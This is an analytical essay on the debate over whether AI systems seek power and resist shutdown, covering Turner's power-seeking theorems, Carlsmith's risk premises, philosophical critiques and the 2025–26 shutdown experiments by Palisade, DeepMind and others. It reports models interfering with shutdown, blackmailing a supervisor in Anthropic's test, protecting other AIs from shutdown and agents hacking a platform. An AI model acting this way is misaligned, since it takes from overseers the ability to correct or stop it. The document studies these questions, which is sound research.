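Bengio came to favour leaving goals out of the core of an AI system. In January, Fortune (2026) described his plan for a model that has no agenda and only makes honest predictions, on which people could build more capable systems. Bengio argued that such a model would be far less prone to deception, whereas systems trained to achieve outcomes can learn to mislead people or resist shutdown. In February, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that models in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown while pursuing objectives. LeCun's design has the machine pursue objectives and depends on getting them right, so by 2026 the two men differed over whether the most capable systems should have goals at all.

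The coffee robot is a problem for Bengio's plan too. An honest predictor that estimates how likely each action is to bring the coffee will give 0.99 for leaving the human alone and 1 for disabling the human. A machine built to pick the action with the higher number would therefore disable the human, as Russell's robot does. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that a predictor can become an agent in this way, and admitted that he could have explained this part of the plan better. His solution is to also estimate how likely the action is to meet a safety goal, and to reject any question on which the predictor has low confidence in its answer. The second measure is meant to stop an agent from seeking out the predictor's errors, the weakness Bengio had described to LeCun in 2019.

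In 2019 Bengio thought it reasonable to expect that people would solve the alignment problem. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1 per cent chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable. He now makes Russell's argument himself in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), saying that nobody gives an AI system the goal of surviving, but staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. Nothing suggests that the Facebook thread changed his mind.

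Bengio adds a second source of self-preservation. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, and people want to survive. Russell has also taken up this idea. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he said in November that the instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat. Imitation is a better answer to LeCun and Zador's article than the coffee robot was, because a machine can copy the habits of evolved animals without having evolved itself. Self-preservation that comes from a task should disappear when survival does not help with the task, but self-preservation that comes from imitation might persist. Imitation also more easily explains the experiments Bengio cites, in which AI systems protected other AI systems from shutdown.

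LeCun has changed his view least. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed OpenAI for "horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents totally preventable. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and "crazy", and said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push. These comments do not answer their arguments, just as Russell's remark about "very simple terms" did not answer LeCun's.

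LeCun's explanation concedes more to Russell than LeCun may have intended. It describes a machine that does harm while doing exactly what it was asked, as Russell did in 2019, and by LeCun's own account a leading company had left out the brakes. Bengio says instead that agents in the recent incidents pursued goals "nobody had specified". The two accounts may differ only over what counts as asking, since an instruction to score well on a test does not mention breaking into another company. In LeCun's defence, he said in 2019 that there would be mistakes, as when early jetliners lost their wings, and that people would correct them. If he is right, serious incidents should become rarer as companies build better sandboxes. Bengio thinks they could become more severe as AI grows more capable, unless developers change how they train it.

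## The power-seeking theorems: what a proof did for the dispute

Alex Turner had complained that nobody in the Facebook thread asked how likely seeking power is to be a machine's best plan. He was already working on an answer. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that, in a simplified kind of environment, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions, in a special sense of "most". They hoped the proof would clarify the dispute between researchers who expected intelligent machines to seek power and those, like LeCun and Zador, who thought this expectation came from treating machines as human. They substantially revised the paper before it appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

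### Turning power into a number

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the model behind Russell's coffee robot. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and his co-authors used optimal policies to represent "highly intelligent agents".

They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and a person in handcuffs has little. To measure the power an agent has in a state *s*, they imagined drawing its reward function at random, working out how well the best policy would do from there, and averaging over all the draws:

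POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the most the agent can earn starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. The formula subtracts this reward because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, a machine stays in one state for good, and the reward there averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A machine that can settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average.

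### Counting the orderings

These averages depend on which reward functions are included. If all of them rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore took a reward function and considered every way of rearranging its values among the states. They compared this to a vote in which each arrangement supports one action or another.

Suppose a machine can either shut down at once or carry on and settle in state A or state B. Its reward depends only on the final state, and the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1.

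| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutdown is best in two of the six orderings, and carrying on is best in four. If shutdown is best in an ordering, swapping its reward with A's makes A best, and swapping it with B's makes B best. Each ordering in which shutdown is best therefore has two partners in which carrying on is best. If the machine could settle in 99 states besides shutdown, shutdown would be best in only one ordering in a hundred.

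The theorem extends this swap to larger environments. Suppose that the outcomes available after one action, once relabelled, include a copy of all the outcomes available after another, and that the two sets do not overlap. Then at least as many arrangements of reward favour the action with the larger set. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that if an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and can choose among several states where it could stay for ever, it will tend not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is one such state, and so is the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. Most arrangements of reward therefore favour dodging the ghost, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

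### What the theorem leaves open

The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that most real tasks are not fully observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. It also states that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

In the theorem, "most" gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers do not choose rewards at random. Russell had shown that one objective gives a robot reason to prevent shutdown, and the theorem shows that most objectives do. LeCun replied that competent people would choose from the minority that do not, and counting the possibilities does not refute that. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concedes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that it might be hard to find one without bad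 incentives.

The model also contains no people. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but says there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

Even within the model, the best plan does not always seek POWER. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives the agent a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, yet north-east is the best first move two times in three. This can happen if the northern road leads to one final state but allows the agent to turn back, while the north-eastern road leads one way to two others. An agent at the northern junction can still reach all three states, so it has more POWER there. But if it wants one of the two north-eastern states, going north first delays it.

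### Agents that are not optimal

The restriction to optimal agents turned out to be unnecessary. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced it with a condition called retargetability. A decision procedure has some adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Suppose each setting that makes the agent choose death can be matched with *n* settings of its own that make it choose something else. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This result was stronger as well as broader, because the 2021 theorem had guaranteed only that survival would be at least as common as death.

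The table shows why the agent need not be optimal for the result to hold. If it seeks the lowest reward, it still chooses shutdown in only two of the six orderings. If it accepts any final state worth at least 2 and picks among those at random, it shuts down a third of the time on average across the orderings. Turner concluded that making agents less ambitious would not remove the problem, because any procedure that ranks plans only by their expected utility can be retargeted in this way. A system that imitates people is different, since nobody can redirect it just by changing a utility function.

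Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, whatever items the designers rewarded, so its training was not retargetable towards the other rooms. A better explorer could learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earned more reward than a nearby key. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they become more useful, and that the agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown because they were not yet capable enough. This is plausible, but the argument for extending the result from a video game to the real world is informal.

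### Turner's second thoughts

Turner had doubts about the approach even before the second paper. In September 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from advanced AI. In 2022 he argued that researchers were wrong to assume that a trained system tries to obtain reward. Reward changes the network during training so that some behaviour becomes more likely, but the finished network need not seek reward, just as a dog trained with biscuits need not come to care only about biscuits.

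He later wrote that the 2021 paper made this mistake "super strongly" and the 2022 paper less so. He came to think that studying optimal policies was misleading for alignment. He was reluctant to publicise the second paper because he feared it would encourage worries about utility maximisers that he thought were subtly misguided. He remained proud of the theorems and has not withdrawn them, but he did withdraw the assumption that connected them to trained systems.

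This is an unusually clear public change of mind, though Turner seems to have reached it by thinking about how training works, and no opponent argued him into it. It also brought him closer to LeCun's 2019 claim that nearly every AI system was trained in advance and then did its job without regard to the objective.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The theorems concern only part of the case for catastrophe. In the best-known version of the whole case, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

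1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 per cent).
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost power entirely (40 per cent).
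6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product of these probabilities is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Each figure is conditional on the previous claims, so his method avoids Shapira's objection to Hanson, who had multiplied seven probabilities as if they were independent. It also lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every figure except the third, and would put that at 10 per cent, gets a total of about 1.3 per cent.

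Carlsmith also answered LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution. He was relying on instrumental convergence, not on the fact that humans seek power. But he thought a stronger version of their objection was that evolution was not aimed at producing animals that avoid seeking power, and that developers who do aim for this in AI may find it fairly easy. This objection questions the third premise, which counting reward functions cannot settle.

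### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on a stronger kind of instrumental convergence than anyone has established. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but the case for catastrophe depends on the third.

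Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow had already objected to the move from the first claim to the second. His example is that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, they may mean that having resources would be useful or that trying to get them would be rational. Switching between these meanings is an equivocation, in the terms used for the earlier debates. Gallow calls it a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker relies on a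 harder claim but defends an easier one when challenged.

Gallow then tested the harder claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires, and asking which choices Sia would be more likely than chance to make. He found that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later, but he found no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. If Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk. The first and third biases can also conflict, because an act that keeps more choices open may make the future harder to predict.

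Gallow's results depend on how he spread probabilities over Sia's desires. He assumed that knowing how much Sia values one possible world tells us nothing about how much it values another. A reader of an online draft objected that real agents value similar worlds similarly. In his replies to commenters, Gallow accepted that this was the place to object, but asked which distribution he should use instead. This was a reasonable way to share the burden of proof, because anyone who claims or denies that "most" goals favour power has to say how they are counting.

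### Three charges against the theorem

Thorstad's first charge against Turner's theorem is premise shifting. He thinks the theorem at best supports the claim that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That would help to show that people could not stop such an AI, but not that an AI would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Turner and his coauthors had offered only a conjecture for this step. The charge is correct, though it may understate why shutdown matters. A machine that prevents its own shutdown has already taken away one of people's means of correcting it, whatever else it goes on to do.

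The second charge is that the threat may not be durable, because it might have an easy fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 100 states and there were two other places to settle, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 100 out of every 102 orderings of the rewards. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown would then imply that most agents would enter Dreamland.

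Nobody expects this to work. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between one harmless dream and another. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If 100 dream states should count as one, then somebody has to say which real-world states should count separately, and that depends on what the agent cares about. This seems to be the strongest of his three charges. Turner had already accepted something close to it in an online discussion, when he said that whether agents eventually break a vase may depend on how finely the model divides up the final states.

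The third charge is that permutations have no bearing on what motivates an agent. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would lead it to act differently. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. We can't conclude that this person was lucky to turn out decent just because swapping the values they put on the two outcomes would produce a robber, or because there are many more possible crimes than good deeds. If training reliably gives an AI roughly the right values, the number of wrong values it could have had is irrelevant.

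Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer by explaining how the permutations might come about. They start from CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, had fitted the training equally well.

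More generally, training does not constrain how an agent values states it has never visited. Rearranging the rewards of those states produces another goal that would have led to the same behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent might be able to shut down or go on to any of *n* unfamiliar states that it can revisit indefinitely. The swapping argument then applies again, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. This fraction is two-thirds with two such states, as in the table, and 99 per cent with 99.

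This answers Turner's worry about reward and part of Thorstad's, because it concerns the goal an agent learned, which need not be the reward it was trained on. But Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions it needs. The agent must learn a goal at all, care a great deal about the distant future, and be unable to return to any state it saw in training. Most importantly, the learned goal must be a random pick from all those that fit its training. CoinRun itself fits that last assumption poorly, since the agent learned a simple goal very close to the intended one. If training usually goes wrong in small, predictable ways, counting every possible error does little to predict what will happen.

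Thorstad argues that the errors shrink as systems improve. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Would it give every living person tumours to test treatments? It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad contrasts this with agents in simple games, which exploit badly specified goals because they understand nothing else about what people want. His example counts against the idea that advanced AI will take every instruction literally. But it shows what a model says about an imaginary case, and the dispute is about what a capable agent does when it has a task to finish. Researchers have since begun to test such behaviour directly.

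He also notices that "misaligned" covers very different things. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is, strictly speaking, misaligned. It is easy to believe that developers will often build systems like that, but much harder to believe that they will often build ones that put hardly any value on human control of the future. Anyone who establishes the first claim and then relies on the second is equivocating. Carlsmith's numbered premises make this equivocation easier to catch, but they don't prevent it.

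### How much convergence survives

The most careful defence was the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answered Gallow and an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney dropped the rewards, discount rates and repeated visits of Turner's model. In his model, an agent works through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes.

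Tarsney distinguished three strengths of convergence. An agent with randomly generated goals may be at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the other, strictly more likely to choose it, or certain to. If everything the agent could do from one position is also possible from another, and the second offers something extra, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the second. If the second extends its abilities in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. Survival meets the first of these conditions when a living agent can produce whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, as it usually can, and can do other things too. This supports Omohundro and Bostrom on self-preservation without assuming a survival instinct.

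But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no ranking of options by power can cover all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the rest at a sixth each. An agent that finds all but one outcome perfect takes the first option, because it can rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one of the four takes the second, which gives it a half chance of getting that outcome instead of a third. So ranking either option as giving more power would fail to predict what both agents do.

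Tarsney concluded that the convergence thesis predicts most about agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Nearly any goal would give an agent a reason to want a position from which it could bring about almost any outcome. In a world of many competing agents, where trying to gain power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may predict fairly little. This makes the dispute about drives depend on the dispute about takeoff. Someone who expects one system to become far more capable than all others, as Yudkowsky did, has more reason to worry about convergent drives than someone who expects many systems of similar ability, as Hanson did.

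Tarsney's definition does not make power scarce, either. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power only when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney did not settle when an agent that seeks power will also try to take it from others, so he left the gap that Turner and his co-authors had admitted.

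### Goals and intelligence

One of the three biases Gallow found was towards preserving desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is irrational in the relevant sense only if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not irrational at any point.

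The usual reply is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he cares now about whether people die later. In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one participant said that this kind of caring is what it means to have a final goal. Another preferred to define a final goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, so that an agent might pursue a goal without caring whether it still has that goal tomorrow. Gallow's agent, like Gandhi, judges future outcomes by its present desires, which is why Gallow found a bias that the other three philosophers say is not rationally required. Which kind of agent developers are building depends on how they train it, not on how we define a final goal.

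The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue more generally that the case for existential risk equivocates between two senses of "intelligence". When people predict that AI will surpass us, they mean general intelligence like our own, which includes the ability to reflect on our goals and reject some as not worth pursuing. When people say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at finding means to given ends. An AI with the first kind may question an order to fill the world with paperclips, but nobody has yet shown that an AI with only the second would surpass people in every way that matters.

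Bostrom has a good answer, because he said that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A machine that was much better than people at persuasion, engineering and strategy could be dangerous even if it never examined its goals, and if it did examine them, it might not change them. But defenders who keep to this sense throughout have to show that such skill is enough to defeat human opposition. They cannot assume this just because the machine is "superintelligent".

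The theorems used yet another sense of "intelligent". Turner and his co-authors represented a highly intelligent agent by a policy that is optimal for a fixed reward, and their model gives such an agent no way to reconsider its goal. Thorstad, by contrast, argues that a superintelligent system would be good enough at moral learning to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. He and they can therefore agree on every line of the proof while thinking of different kinds of systems.

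### What readers made of the proof

Soon after the broader version of the paper came out, a commenter on an online forum pressed Turner on exactly which environments it covered. The commenter described a car on a one-way street that can park or drive on, where the last space stands for shutdown. With four spaces, the best one lies ahead of the first in 18 of the 24 possible rankings, so the car usually drives on, even though staying put keeps more options open. Turner replied that most cars still would not end up in the last space, and that the example broke one of the theorem's conditions because parking and driving on did not lead to separate sets of outcomes. He agreed that the paper had failed to state the general principle and needed fixing.

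The commenter also pointed out that if one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, no policy can be sure of reaching a particular ending, so the proof no longer applies as written. Turner thought it was common sense that a little randomness would not make agents stop trying to stay alive. He is probably right, but this is another informal argument, and the paper lists irregular randomness as a difficulty.

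Hanson and Yudkowsky never had an exchange like this, in which a critic could construct a tiny world and the author could name the condition it violated. The explicit conditions helped the philosophers too. Thorstad could build Dreamland, an absurd case that satisfies the theorem's conditions, only because they were stated so clearly. Few arguments about AI have been used so much by both sides. Krakovna and Kramar reused Turner's mathematics to defend the conclusion, and Tarsney borrowed the idea of counting permutations.

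The same commenter also complained that the title could suggest that the paper proved a central argument for AI risk. A prominent critic of such arguments had apparently taken an early version for a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner answered that he had since added more caveats than most authors do, and said, "At some point, you're hedging too much." His caveats are clear, but the title has none of them, and its three main words, "tend", "seek" and "power", all have technical meanings that a casual reader will not guess. Someone who reads in the paper's abstract that "most reward functions" make it optimal to seek power will naturally think of most of the AI systems that people might build.

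The prestige of a proof also made it attractive for persuading people. One commenter told Turner that they often sent DeepMind researchers to the paper, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's essay. The paper may well have led some of them to take the question seriously. But those readers already knew how to work with Markov decision processes. They most needed a reason to think that trained systems resemble optimal ones, an assumption Turner later gave up. Turner came to wish he had stopped working on the subject sooner, and doubted that anyone would look back on his theorems as having made the difference to AI alignment.

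None of this produced an observation that both sides agreed would count for or against their views. Turner did suggest a test, in which researchers could train agents in simulated worlds under many different reward functions and measure how easily a change of reward redirects them. If reasonable changes rarely redirected the agents, he wrote, retargetable training could not be the source of any convergent drives.

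## Shutdown experiments, 2025 and 2026: whether demonstrations settle the question of drives

By 2025 researchers could look for instrumental drives in commercial language models, without having to train special agents for the purpose, as Turner had suggested doing. Some sceptics had said that such demonstrations could change their minds. The AI safety group Palisade Research produced the best-known one with a list of easy maths problems. Critics answered it with their own experiments, which nobody could have done in the earlier disputes.

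### Palisade's maths test

Palisade gave each model a set of simple problems to solve one at a time on a test computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request for a problem would shut the computer down. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the set. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on answering.

OpenAI's model o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then added a sentence telling the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three models still interfered in some runs. All three were OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models complied with or without it.

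These runs showed that a current model can interfere with a shutdown without being asked to. They didn't show why the models interfered, because the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept being switched off, and nobody had told them which instruction came first.

In July 2025 Palisade tried several clearer wordings of the shutdown instruction, and resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs after Palisade told it to accept shutdown even if it had not completed the task. OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's standing instructions more weight than a user's message, but when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction into the developer's instructions, the models disobeyed it more often.

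Palisade also looked for signs that the models valued their own survival. When it warned them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model it tested. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction because it was so unrealistic.

### DeepMind's reply

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, suspected that the two orders explained the result. They rebuilt the test from transcripts Palisade had published and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through five versions, 1,000 times each.

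| What DeepMind told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

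OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. DeepMind used a stricter measure than Palisade, which counted only successful interference. A model that looked around the computer before complying failed DeepMind's test. This helps to explain why Gemini obeyed the plain instruction in all of Palisade's runs but in only 84 per cent of DeepMind's.

The researchers also examined the reasoning Gemini wrote while working. In 89 per cent of the runs that failed despite the plain instruction, that reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. One researcher compared this to an escape room in which a player who has just found the key hears a voice say that taking it will end the game early. The player may well decide that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

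When an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate is very probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.3 per cent for Gemini and 0.6 per cent for the other two. DeepMind had therefore ruled out, for these models in this test, a survival drive strong enough to override a clear order, though its researchers said a weak preference was still possible. They also changed two things at once, because the successful wording both set the priority and explained how to comply. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of the earlier failures may have been attempts to obey.

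### Palisade's further runs

Palisade later tested thirteen models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports how often they resisted shutdown. Without any instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A sentence telling them to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, and in 2 per cent when the instruction was to take priority "over literally any other".

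So a plain request does not work on every leading model. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's findings, because DeepMind had not tested Grok 4 and had found Palisade's wordings less effective than its own.

A member of Palisade's team replied that the disagreement did not depend on whether some wording brought the rate to zero. There are so many possible prompts that somebody can always find one that removes a particular behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to use an example of a behaviour to explain when and why it occurs. That is a fair answer to DeepMind, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from 79 runs out of 100 under Palisade's first prompt.

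Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and probably will in future. He denies that this tells us much about how they would behave if carrying on would cause a catastrophe. The maths test was a single task with nothing serious at stake. When models were told not to resist, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer wording removed it in the models DeepMind tried. The low stakes seem to matter most, since a model that ignores a shutdown notice during a maths test might still stop when lives depend on it. His point about the single model needs qualifying, because three models resisted about nine times in ten when nobody had told them not to.

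### Finding the crux

The most useful argument took place in the comments under DeepMind's results. A critic wrote that the researchers had confirmed the theory they seemed to doubt. The critic argued that people had always used "instrumental convergence" to mean that an AI that has to finish some problems has a reason to avoid being switched off halfway.

One of the DeepMind researchers answered by separating two claims. The narrow claim is that a model resists shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model is working on. The general claim is that training has made the model protect itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow claim explained everything in the test, and said they no longer counted the test as evidence for the general one.

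The last row of the table supports this distinction. The models accepted shutdown once they had handed in their answers, as LeCun had expected of a robot that has delivered its coffee. Russell's coffee argument predicts the same behavior, so the result is evidence against a survival instinct but not against his argument.

The critic replied that the distinction made little difference to the danger, because a model that works out afresh in every session that staying on is useful will behave much like one with a constant drive to stay on. The researcher called this a crux, because if people can set a model's goal in each session, they can also give it limits that override the goal, which makes the problem much easier to manage.

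They then looked for a test, and the critic asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent, with no mention of shutdown, would remove the resistance. Neither expected it to. The researcher's reason was that a model in such a strange situation cannot tell what the user intends. Their shared prediction weakens the case for relying on limits, because it means people must name each unwanted behaviour in advance. LeCun's safeguards had the same problem with Zador's force field. Even so, within a few comments the two had distinguished the claims, named a crux and made a prediction, which Hanson and Yudkowsky did not do in a month.

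### Lessons from the apes

In the same month, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, criticised the wider field these experiments belong to. It compared research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many scientists believed that apes were close to learning language. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had shared the excitement, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

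Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks the same mistakes, and they call for four changes. Researchers should report how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances, instead of relying on striking examples. They should include control conditions that could reveal a more ordinary explanation. They should define scheming, and say what would count as evidence of it, before they design scenarios. And they should avoid words such as "pretends" or "knows" unless the experiment has established the state of mind those words imply. For instance, a model deceives someone only if it retains an accurate picture of the facts while giving a false one. Summerfield and colleagues also recommend adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design and carry out studies together.

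Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two. Summerfield and colleagues use this example, their best, to argue that many reports of models avoiding shutdown also involve conflicting instructions and sound menacing only because of the story around them. The comparison suggests a control that would be easy to add to Palisade's test. The notice could say that the next request will delete the remaining problems, without mentioning the model or its computer. If models interfered just as often, they would be protecting the task and not themselves.

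Together, Palisade and DeepMind met several of these demands. Palisade reported rates and published its code and transcripts, and DeepMind supplied controls. The ape comparison also fails in one important respect. Terrace's discovery of the prompting showed that Nim's apparent ability to form sentences was not real. DeepMind found that unclear orders had led models to interfere with a shutdown, but the models had still interfered, and a company that gives unclear orders could get the same result. DeepMind's researchers made this point themselves, and described the danger as one of accidents rather than of models with their own agenda.

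Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that one example is enough to warn of a worst case. They answer that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, only repetition shows whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. They concede that apes did not improve from month to month as AI does, and that the need for speed sometimes justifies publishing early, but they reject the suggestion that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are high. This seems right as a rule for inquiry, but a company deciding whether to release a model can still act on a modest probability, provided it does not describe that probability as a finding.

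### One behaviour, several labels

By October most of the news coverage had settled on the phrase "survival drive". TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reported that models may be developing one, and Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* also used the phrase. Palisade's researchers had said in July that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and one they mostly did not find convincing.

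In disputes of this kind, one person typically calls the behaviour self-preservation. A sceptic says the model was only obeying its instruction to finish, and the first person replies that an instrumental drive is nothing more than that. A third suggests that the model was imitating rogue AIs from fiction. Each explanation fits what has already happened, so nobody has to withdraw anything. The term "self-preservation" causes the most trouble because, like "instinct" in the Facebook thread, it can mean either valuing survival for its own sake or avoiding shutdown as a means to something else.

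The labels do imply different predictions, and other experiments help test them. In one by Anthropic, which Thorstad describes, a model reads fictional emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and had not seen such behaviour in real use. In a further version, most models still resorted to blackmail even though Anthropic gave them no goal and said that their replacement would share their priorities.

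*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an April 2026 study in which researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models orders that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. They found that models disobeyed to protect it.

| Change to the situation | Prediction if the model only wants to finish its task | Prediction if it values its own survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
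| Shutdown comes after the task | It complies | It resists | Three models complied every time |
| The model will not run again | No change | Resistance rises | It rose with Palisade's wording; DeepMind's models, with clear priorities, still complied |
| The model has no assigned goal but faces replacement | It complies | It resists | Most models blackmailed |
| Another AI faces shutdown | It complies | It complies | Models protected the other AI |

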